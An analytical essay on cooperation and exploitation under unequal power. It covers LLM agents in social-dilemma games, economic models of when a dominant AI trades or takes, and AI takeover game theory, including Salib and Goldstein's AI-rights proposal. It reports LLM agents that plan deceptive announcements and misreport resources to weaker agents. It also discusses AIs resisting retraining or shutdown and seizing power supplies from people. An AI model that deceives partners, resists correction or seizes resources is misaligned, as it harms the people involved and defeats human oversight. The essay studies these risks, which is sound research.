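A single Llama 4 Maverick agent averaged 0.82 in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Elsewhere the gaps were much smaller, at most 0.45 in a public goods game.

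Llama was in a worse position than an extorted agent. An agent facing an extortioner gains by cooperating, but Llama could have had a payoff of at least 2 in every round by ordering the expensive meal instead of cooperating. Repeated play gives an agent the chance to stop cooperating, but Llama mostly continued.

Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. In support of this, Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, averaging 0.23 among the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents. But all-Llama groups nearly always ordered cheap meals after announcing expensive ones, so Llama can't simply have been doing what the others announced. A general habit of ordering cheaply may explain part of its losses.

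Those all-Llama groups also show why broken announcements are a poor measure of exploitation. They broke 98.4% of their announcements, yet averaged 2.99, almost the full gain from cooperation. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% and averaged 2, because they announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models did the same at first. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals, but they still weren't cooperating and got 2 each.

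Most of the deception seems to have been planned. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were in the plan. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal what drove their choices.

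No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Across the six games, Claude broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 between 15.3% and 96.7%, and Llama between 10.2% and 98.6%. The paper's statement that a single model ranged from 0% to 98.6% combines Claude's lowest figure with Llama's highest. An agent's honesty in one kind of interaction is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

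### When the stronger agent has less to gain

The agents in all these games had equal power. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studies a donation game in which one agent has more influence over its partner's payoff than the partner has over that agent's. The stronger agent's donation gives the weaker one (1 + a)b, and the weaker agent's donation gives the stronger one (1 − a)b. These benefits add up to 2b and each donation still costs c, so the joint gain from mutual cooperation is the same at every value of a.

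An agent's threshold is still its cost divided by the benefit it receives, so the stronger agent does at least as well by cooperating when

w ≥ c/((1 − a)b).

The weaker agent's threshold is c/((1 + a)b), which is lower, so the stronger agent's threshold decides whether cooperation can last. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Power gap a | Stronger agent's gain per meeting | Weaker agent's gain per meeting | Lowest w for the stronger agent | Lowest w for the weaker agent |
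|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |

When a is 2/3 or higher, cooperation is impossible however long the relationship lasts, because the stronger agent gets back no more than it gives. Below 2/3, the stronger agent is the first to defect. At a = 0.5 and w = 0.5, for example, lasting cooperation is worth 1 to it and a single betrayal is worth 1.5. The weaker agent is willing to cooperate, but it has no reason to start if it expects to be betrayed.

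The stronger agent can exploit its partner without being greedier, because the weaker agent has too little to offer, and so too little to withhold as a punishment. Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments that found similar behavior in people: those who had less to gain from cooperation defected more.

The model leaves out payments, which could solve much of the problem. At a = 2/3, the two agents still produce 4 together, but all of it goes to the weaker one. To give the stronger agent a reason to cooperate, the weaker one has to give up part of this gain. If it adds a payment of 1 to each donation, the stronger agent gains 1 per meeting and the weaker one 3, and cooperation can last whenever w is at least 1/2.

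Colnaghi and colleagues also studied the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and the road gets cleared if at least one of them shovels. Clearing it costs 2c in total, whether they share the work or one does it alone, and the benefits are again (1 + a)b for the weaker driver and (1 − a)b for the stronger.

With b = 3, c = 1 and equal power, a driver who digs alone gets 1, and both drivers get 0 if nobody digs. Unlike in a single donation game, each would therefore rather dig alone than have nobody dig, though each would still prefer to leave the work to the other. One driver digging alone also produces as much in total as two digging together, whereas a lone donor produces only half as much as two donors.

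If the same agent is always the stronger one, the threshold for lasting cooperation is the same in the snowdrift and donation games. The games differ when power varies from one meeting to the next. In the snowdrift game, if repeat meetings are fairly unlikely, the most successful strategy is to reciprocate with equals and stronger partners but leave the digging to weaker ones. At a = 0.5, a weaker agent that digs alone gets 2.5 and the stronger one gets 1.5. The weaker agent can expect the other to dig when their positions are reversed. In the donation game, strategies that depend on relative power almost never do better than strategies that treat everyone alike.

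### A sudden switch to selfish play

Because of the threshold, a small change in power can end cooperation. At w = 0.8, for example, cooperation can last only if the power gap is no more than about 0.58. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a similarly abrupt change in agents running on Google's Gemini Pro, although the source of inequality was different.

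In one of the games, each agent chooses a quantity to buy, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they buy. If both value a unit at 15, selfish play leads each to buy 5 units and gain 25. If both buy only 3.75 units, each gains about 28. Over several rounds, the agents reached this cooperative outcome without communicating.

Yao and colleagues then gave the two agents different valuations. When the difference was small, the agents still held back and acted alike, but when it was large, each played its selfish best response. The change was sudden, but the paper doesn't give the size of the difference at which it happened.

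The game's payoffs suggest a reason. The agent with the higher valuation is powerful because it does well even if the other doesn't hold back. If the valuations are 20 and 15, selfish play gives the stronger agent about 69, while buying equal quantities gives it at most 50. Even at 16 and 15, buying equal quantities gives it no more than selfish play. An agent that takes cooperation to mean buying as much as its partner will therefore stop cooperating even when the gap in valuations is small.

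But both agents can do better than selfish play. At valuations of 20 and 15, selfish play gives them payoffs of about 69 and 11, while buying 7.5 and 3 units would give them about 71 and 13.5. To find such a deal, the agents would have to accept unequal quantities, which was difficult because neither knew the other's valuation and each assumed the other's was like its own.

This result may not generalize, because Yao and colleagues coached the agents to cooperate. In another game, for example, they told the agents that they would all gain by lowering their bids together and should punish anyone who exploited them. Agents without such advice might not have cooperated at all. The cooperation also faded as the last round approached, even between agents with equal valuations.

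### When unequal power helps

Inequality doesn't always make cooperation harder. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies two other sources of power: how much an agent can contribute and how productive its contributions are. In its two-player game, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity and splits the total equally between the players.

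A player with endowment e and productivity r gets back re/2 if it contributes everything, so contributing costs it (1 − r/2)e. Its benefit from cooperation is half of what the other player's contribution produces. As in the donation game, the cost divided by the benefit is the lowest continuation probability at which the player will cooperate, and the higher of the two players' thresholds determines whether cooperation can last. The last two columns below are calculated from the numbers Hauser and colleagues used in an experiment.

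| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for full cooperation | Surplus from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 60 |
| More to the more productive player | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 75 |
| More to the less productive player | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none | 45 |

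When the players differ in productivity, giving the more productive one a larger endowment makes cooperation both easier to sustain and more valuable. Cooperation is easiest to sustain when that player gets about 69% of the total. When the less productive player has the larger endowment, it ends the round with 72.5 under full cooperation but can keep 75 by contributing nothing, so cooperation fails.

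The experiment, with about 200 pairs of people, broadly confirmed this. The surplus was highest when the more productive player had the larger endowment, and most of these richer players gave the same share of their endowment as their partner. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down. The richer player then often gave only the same amount as their partner, which was a smaller share of their endowment.

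This result agrees with Colnaghi and colleagues' once we account for how much each player loses by giving, although the two look opposed. In the best treatment, the more productive player gives its partner about 71 and receives only about 16, which is a power gap of 0.63. Under Colnaghi and colleagues' assumptions, a gap that large would make cooperation very fragile. Here the stronger player cooperates anyway because it recovers 95% of its contribution, so it loses only 3.75 when it contributes 75. Power over a partner's payoff does much less harm when the stronger side loses little by giving than when it loses as much as the weaker side does.

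Even so, Hauser and colleagues found that extreme inequality always prevents cooperation. If one player has nearly everything, the other has almost nothing to withhold. Choosing the right amount of inequality also requires knowing how productive each player is, which may be hard to judge.

Unequal power to punish has mixed effects. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) had strong and weak punishers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma together. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well had no further benefit, and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

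The same researchers returned to the question in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), using a game in which players could choose how much to invest in cooperation. Colnaghi and colleagues report that differences in the power to punish did promote cooperation in that version. They also cite evidence that this power works better when the stronger side uses it to encourage joint cooperation than to exploit its partner.

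### The power to replace a partner

Refusal is an extorted agent's main defense, but it works only if the extortioner needs that particular partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested what happens when one side can find a replacement. In each group, one student played a 60-round prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this central player could swap one of the two for a waiting fourth student after every ten rounds. The others had no such choice.

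Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if it cooperated clearly less than its partners but still left them better off cooperating than not. Of the central players who could not replace partners, 1 of 17 met this description, compared with 13 of 29 who could. Because the central position was assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that the power to replace partners encourages extortion.

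Those 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, and their partners earned 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, each side earned 22.1 cents. Mutual defection paid 10 cents. The extortioners earned 17.1 cents more than that and their partners 6.1 cents more, a ratio of about 2.8, which is close to the factor of 3 in Press and Dyson's example. The two sides together earned about 43 cents with an extortioner and 44 without, so extortion mostly moved money from the partners to the extortioners.

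Extortioners cooperated in only 37% of rounds, but their partners cooperated in 59%. The partners had little choice, because the few who tried to resist soon lost their places, and students on the sidelines earned nothing. Still, 16 of the 29 central players who had this power did not become extortioners.

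## When a dominant agent trades and when it takes

The central players in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment could replace any one partner, but they still needed somebody to play with, whereas a dominant agent may not need anyone. The standard economic argument for expecting it to trade anyway is that even an agent that is worse at everything can have something worth buying.

### Comparative advantage

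Suppose a strong agent can make 100 designs or run 100 tests in an hour, while a weak agent can make 1 design or run 10 tests. The strong agent is faster at both, but it gives up one design for every test it runs, while the weak agent gives up only a tenth of a design. The weak agent therefore has a comparative advantage in testing.

If they trade at half a design per test, the weak agent gets 5 designs for 10 tests, when it could have made only 1 design by itself. The strong agent gives up 5 designs for those tests, when running them itself would have meant making 10 fewer designs. Each hour of trade therefore leaves the weak agent 4 designs better off and the strong agent 5. Any rate between 0.1 and 1 design per test benefits both, and where the rate falls in that range depends on their bargaining power.

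*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an everyday example. Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

These calculations compare trading with being left alone, and they assume that Alice won't take over Betty's office and keep it. A dominant agent could seize what a weaker agent has, and comparative advantage gives it no reason to trade instead.

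### When taking beats trading

Suppose the weak agent works on computers that would yield 20 designs an hour in the strong agent's hands. Trade is worth 5 designs an hour to the strong agent, and the computers are worth 20. Taking them is the better choice when

value of what is seized − cost of seizing it > value of all future trade.

Over 1,000 hours, the computers yield 20,000 designs and trade yields 5,000, so the strong agent gains more by taking the computers unless the seizure loses it the equivalent of more than 15,000 designs. Over 10,000 hours, that threshold rises to 150,000. A longer future favored cooperation in the donation game because a betrayal brought a single gain. Here the strong agent gains from the computers every hour but bears the losses from seizing them only once. A longer future protects the weak agent only if what it owns can't go on producing. For example, if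 it owned only 200 finished designs, the strong agent would get as much from 40 hours of trade as from stealing them.

Cheaper tests wouldn't help, because even if the weak agent ran its 10 tests for nothing, it would save the strong agent only 10 designs an hour. The weak agent would do better to rent out its computers. At a rent of 10 designs an hour, each agent gets 10 from renting instead of the 5 it got by trading tests. Taking the computers then pays only if it costs less than the rent, which comes to 10,000 designs over 1,000 hours. The weak agent could lower the rent to 1 design an hour, which is what it can make alone, and taking would then pay only if it cost less than 1,000 designs. But the strong agent also needs a reason to keep paying rent once it has the computers.

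### What protects the weaker agent

A strong agent that might lose a fight has to consider what it could lose. In the example, it makes 100 designs in an hour alone, 105 with trade and 120 with the seized computers. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it needs at least an 87.5% chance of winning to do as well on average by seizing the computers as by trading, even if the attempt itself uses no resources.

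The weak agent can also make itself less worth robbing. If it can wreck three quarters of its computers before it loses them, the rest yield only 5 designs an hour, no more than trade does. Salib and Goldstein compare this to an army that burns its own crops as it retreats. They suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. People could live without those chips far more easily than the AI could. If the system were automatic, the threat would be easier to believe.

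Some things can't be seized, such as a weak agent's knowledge of how to run its computers. If the computers yield 20 designs with that knowledge and only 4 without it, the strong agent does better to trade. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a similar point about future output, which nobody can steal because it doesn't exist yet. People who expect to be robbed can produce just enough to live on, so an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance.

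Thompson's basic model adds law to the choice between trading and taking. An AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc that they own, and it can either buy or steal it. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, worse if it buys, and worst if it steals and people punish it. People decide whether to punish after the theft, so they will do it only if it leaves them better off than accepting the loss. Even a harsh penalty therefore won't deter the AI if people would be worse off imposing it.

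Thompson then removes the penalty. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much drives them away. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them something, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose output falls in proportion to the share the AI takes, so that taking 30% leaves output at 70% of its full level. The AI then gets the most by taking half, which gives it a quarter of full output and leaves people another quarter. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that doesn't care about the future.

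An AI that avoids the worst outcome can still exploit people heavily, for example by taking half of what they make by force. Its patience also protects people only while they are the best users of what they own. In the computer example, the strong agent can get at most 10 designs tested an hour through the weak agent's work, but 20 by replacing it, so the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to take the computers.

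### The argument about ants

People often doubt that a very powerful AI would trade with us, because we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the reason we don't isn't that ants have nothing to offer. They could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Nobody can take this work by force, because killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

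Grace thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, so the communication problem wouldn't apply to them.

One reply is that ants with a language still couldn't understand most of the jobs people would want done. Another is that a sufficiently advanced AI might build machines that do anything people can do, more cheaply than it could hire people. Grace partly concedes this, writing that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. But this may happen well after AI becomes very powerful, and people might have niche uses for a while.

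The most important reply is that people take up space and use energy. Whether weakness is dangerous depends on what the stronger side wants. A cafeteria owner who kills the ants loses cheap cleaners, but a builder who kills the ants in a field gains a building site. Grace points out that communication would help even here, since ants that understood a warning could move and save the builder the trouble of killing them. That works only if they have somewhere else to live, and an AI that wanted most of the world's farmland would leave people with no such place.

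A similar argument is that people could offer mosquitoes stored cattle blood in return for never biting anyone again, and that this might be cheaper than wiping them out. Comparing the costs is the right test, but people would have to pay for the blood every year and for extermination only once. If the blood costs 1 a year and extermination costs 50, feeding the mosquitoes is cheaper only for the first 50 years.

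So Grace is right that a large gap in power doesn't rule out trade. But being able to negotiate is much less useful to an agent when the other side mainly wants the land that agent occupies.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, start from a situation in which neither side can trust the other. They consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can plan strategically, and are strong enough that either side might win a fight. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals, and an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing theirs. The payoffs, humans' first, are:

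| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An agent that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for both sides, as defection is in the donation game, and they end with 1,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, but their order depends on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what exists, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

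Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes both sides toward this result. An AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it because it already expects the company to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted would help less than it seems. If the law stops humans from destroying AIs but still allows humans to put them to work, Salib and Goldstein set the payoffs at 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for an AI that obeys. The AI then prefers to obey, because rebelling would get it only 1,000. But if an unopposed attack were originally worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with at most 2,999. Humans would prefer the 3,000 they get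 by leaving the AI alone, and an AI left alone does better by attacking. Humans would also always be tempted to repeal this kind of right, because it only moves value from them to AIs.

A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts instead. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could handle any dispute. For such contracts to be worth having, the AI would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately harmed it.

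In the model, a surprise attack yields 5,000, while each contract is worth 3 to each side. Attacking at the start means giving up all of this trade, so peace is the better choice if it leads to at least 1,667 contracts, which are worth 5,001 to each side.

The calculation weights all contracts equally. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more contracts were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each side values the next contract 1% less than the current one, all future contracts together are worth at most 300, however many there are. For the total to reach 5,000, the discount can be no more than 0.06% per contract. The proposal could still work, since billions of contracts could run at the same time, but trade has to be large as well as long-lasting.

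A bigger problem is that the model treats the spoils of an attack as a fixed 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. This fits the theft of finished goods, but computers, land and power stations keep producing for whoever holds them. When an attacker can seize assets like these, waiting longer doesn't make trade the better choice, as the design example showed.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better to strike. Let V be what each side earns from lasting trade and q the chance that the other side will be peaceful. Peace is worth qV, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Peace is the better choice when

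q ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

At V = 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. At 6,000 it has to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could exploit them, because giving up that advantage is evidence that humans intend to cooperate.

If an AI wouldn't gain more from trading than from taking, people may end the peace before it does anything. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which an AI either cooperates or fights, and people either trust it or try to stop it first. If the AI would gain from a confrontation, or even break even, people have a strong incentive to try to stop it, so peace is not an equilibrium.

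Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace, but both sides had something to offer in these cases, so they are weak evidence about how a partner would act if it could do without the other.

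### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails if an AI can defeat people while losing almost nothing, or if people have nothing left to sell. They think this would take an extraordinarily powerful AI, because people can still have a comparative advantage even when an AI is better at every task.

Whether a dominant AI trades with people or takes from them depends on what it is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time the way a person is. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computing power, it might hire people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so it can pay them in something it values less. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs,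 and it has an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

They also argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as an AI improves, because the AI gives up more when it spends its own time on lesser tasks. The design example shows when this is true. In the table, a test always trades for half a design, and the weak agent's computers always yield a fifth as many designs as the strong agent's own.

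| Strong agent's output per hour | Gain from trade (designs an hour) | Gain from taking (designs an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 designs or 100 tests | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 designs or 100 tests | 95 | 200 |
| 1,000 designs or 1,000 tests | 5 | 200 |
| 100 designs or 1,000 tests | 0 | 20 |

If the strong agent improves only at designing, trade becomes much more valuable, though in this example still less valuable than taking. If it improves equally at both, the value of trade doesn't change, while the value of taking rises tenfold. If it improves only at testing, it gives up a tenth of a design for each test it runs, just as the weak agent does, so neither can gain from trade on any terms.

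Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living either. In the first row, the strong agent would never give more than 10 designs for an hour of the weak agent's work, because it would give up only 10 designs by running the tests itself. If the weak agent needs electricity and repairs worth more than 10 designs an hour, it can't survive on what it earns.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people would be better off than before AI existed. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, and people who get a share x have a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. To match that, they now need a share of 1/s, or 20% if s is 5.

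The AI is fully productive if people get enough resources to keep their labor and infrastructure going. If it takes everything, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of that level, where θ measures its independence. An AI that cares only about its own output would therefore give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. At θ = 0.5 it would give up as much as 50%, which is more than the 20% people need. At θ = 0.9 it would give up at most 10%, and people's payoff is at most 0.39.

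People might still accept, because refusing would leave them with 0.32 if a failed negotiation cost them half of what they had before AI. The two sides would then reach a peaceful agreement that both preferred to conflict, but people would still be much worse off than if the AI had never existed. A large enough threat had the same effect on the weaker side in the earlier bargaining example.

Once the AI is fully independent, people keep only what they can protect by threatening damage. To keep the 20% they need, they must be able to destroy more than 20% of what the AI could produce. The same ability to do damage protects a smaller share of the resources as the AI grows. Being able to destroy 30 units is enough when the AI can produce 100, but it protects only 3% of the resources when the AI can produce 1,000.

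Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but notes that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. The paper also mentions Barnett's argument that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. This is less reassuring if people hold resources the AI wants, and an AI with open-ended goals can use more land and energy whether or not it is hostile to the people who hold them.

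Salib and Goldstein's remedy therefore works only while the AI needs something from people, or while people can make it lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein would try to preserve those conditions by forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and by investing in defenses. If trade is no longer worth much to the AI, those measures alone have to prevent an attack. Mohseni's alternative is an AI that cares about people enough to give them resources for their own sake. If each additional unit of resources becomes more valuable to the AI as it improves, it would have to care about people almost as much as a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants only what is good for them.

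### Trade among the more capable

A dominant group of agents might also leave the weaker ones alone and stop buying from them. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) study an economy with a fixed amount of money, where each agent gets a certain benefit per dollar from each seller, including itself. Each agent chooses fixed fractions of its money to spend on itself and on each of the others. It wants to maximize its long-run average benefit, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back.

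This makes agents reluctant to trade. Suppose agent A gets a benefit of 1 per dollar spent on its own production and 1.5 per dollar spent buying from agent B. If the two have one dollar between them and spend everything on each other, each holds half of it on average, so A's benefit is 0.75 per round. If A spends only on itself while B keeps buying from A, A ends up with the whole dollar and a benefit of 1 per round. B can reason the same way. Trade between them can last only if each gets at least twice as much per dollar from buying from the other as from spending on itself.

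With more agents, a good customer can be worth more than a good supplier. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one seller and 1 from another, yet does best by spending all its money on the second. That seller spends half its money on the agent's products, while the first spends only 1%. Working through the example shows that the agent ends up with about 27% of all the money instead of 3%, though its long-run benefit is only slightly higher (0.274 instead of 0.271).

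The result about capable agents involves two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Cai and colleagues assume that either AI gives every buyer more per dollar than either human does. An AI would therefore benefit more from spending money on itself than from buying from a human, and it would also keep the money. So the AIs never buy from the humans. Money that a human spent on an AI would never return to the humans, so a human who bought from an AI would eventually run out. In every equilibrium, each AI buys only from itself or the other AI, and each human buys only from themselves or the other human.

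This depends largely on the assumption about value for money. In the design example, the strong agent is better at testing but still gains by buying tests from the weak agent, which charges half a design for a test that the strong agent would have to give up a whole design to do itself. The humans in Cai and colleagues' model can't cut their prices or specialize in the tasks at which they are least bad, so comparative advantage can't make trade worthwhile. The model is more informative about an economy in which people have nothing to sell that AIs couldn't make more cheaply themselves.

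Exclusion would also do much less harm than seizure. A weak agent that loses its only customer goes from 5 designs an hour back to 1, while one that loses its computers has nothing. The humans in the model can keep trading with each other because nobody can seize their property and because the model contains no land or energy that the AIs might want to buy. If it did, AIs that bought nothing from people could still outbid them for the land and energy people need to live.

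## Experiments with one dominant agent

Theory can predict when a dominant agent gains by taking from others, but experiments are needed to show what people and language models do with that power. Most of the relevant experiments use a shared resource, such as a fishery, that every agent can draw on and that collapses if they take too much in total.

### The shared-resource dilemma

Suppose four agents share a pool of $120. Each can take up to $30, but keeps only a third of what it takes, and the rest is lost. The four then split whatever remains equally. An agent that takes a dollar keeps 33 cents but loses its own 25-cent share of that dollar, so it gains about 8 cents. The other three lose 75 cents between them.

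If nobody takes anything, each agent gets $30. If all four take $30, the pool is empty and each gets $10. An agent that takes $30 while the others take nothing gets $32.50. Leaving $3 in the pool costs an agent 25 cents and gives each of the others 75 cents, so this is like donating to three partners at once, with the same ratio of benefit to cost as b = 3 and c = 1. Taking the maximum is therefore the dominant strategy, and the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called the ruin of such a resource the tragedy of the commons.

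One agent now moves last and can take as much as it likes. If the others take nothing, this agent gets $40 by emptying the pool and $30 by leaving it alone, so emptying it gains the agent $10 while the others together lose $90. Agents that expect this have little reason to leave money in the pool. Once all $120 has been taken, the four payoffs add up to $40 no matter who took what, so the game is constant-sum. Each dollar a weaker agent leaves behind now costs it 33 cents instead of 8, and the powerful agent gets all 33 cents.

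### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested the effect of giving one person more power, using 280 people in 70 groups of four. Each group played once, anonymously and for real money. In some groups, all four people chose at the same time. In others, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" then saw their choices but had the same $30 limit as the workers. In the rest, three "peasants" chose first, and a "king" could then take everything they had left.

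A purely selfish boss would take $30 whatever the workers did, just as a selfish equal would, so moving last shouldn't matter much by itself. Groups with a boss earned slightly less than groups of equals, but chance could easily explain the gap. With only eight or nine groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Groups with a king earned significantly less than either of the other two kinds.

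On average, each peasant took about $17 of the $30 it could have taken. The king then took about $48 of the remaining $70. At those averages, the king earned about $21.60 and each peasant about $11. Together they made $55, closer to the $40 they would have made by emptying the pool than to the $120 they could have made.

Kings were much less greedy in a version with the same possible payoffs but different ownership. Each person started with $10 of their own, and every dollar they put into a common fund tripled in value. Peasants contributed about as much as peasants had left in the pool in the other version. Yet the kings took only $0.63 from the fund on average, which is equivalent to taking about $31 from the pool. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. In their account, kings see it as generous when peasants contribute their own money and as selfish when they take from a full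 pool, and respond in kind. If that is right, how much a dominant agent takes depends partly on how it sees the others' behavior.

The researchers doubled the number of groups with a king after noticing how large the difference was, which makes their significance tests somewhat less reliable. However, a later experiment supports the main result. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) found that unequal power also lowered the group's earnings when people played repeatedly, and that it did more harm when they took from a pool than when they contributed to one.

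### Language models as bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran the pool version with language models for up to 12 rounds, in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents running on the same model share the $120 pool, and the payoffs above apply in every round. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the $120 cap, so a group that starts with a full pool can take $60 a round indefinitely. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

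In the first of four conditions, four equals choose at the same time. In the second, a boss with the usual $30 limit moves last and sees what the others took. In the third, a king moves last and has no limit. In the fourth, the peasants can't see the size of the pool, and before they choose, the king tells them how big it is, truthfully or not.

The table shows the survival rate, the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Borah ran each condition five times per model.

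| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average fall from equals, these six** | – | 53.3% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
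| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average fall from equals, all eleven** | – | 34.5% | 72.7% | 87.3% |

A boss was usually less destructive than the averages suggest. Six of the eleven models kept the pool from collapsing in every run with a boss, but only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash did so with a king.

A boss could still use its position to get more than the others. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, and its workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total just below $60. In such a round, the boss earns $25.75 and each worker $18.75, whereas four equals taking $15 each would earn $20 each. Much like an extorted partner in a long relationship, the workers lose a little by accommodating the boss but would lose far more if the pool collapsed.

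### Kings that hurt themselves

A king that empties the pool early also reduces its own total earnings. If the peasants take $12 each in every round, as GPT-4o's peasants usually did, $84 is left for the king. If the king takes $24, it earns $23 and the pool refills. If it takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. A king that takes $24 for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth earns $281 in total. So a purely selfish king should hold back until the last round, provided it expects the peasants to keep taking $12 each.

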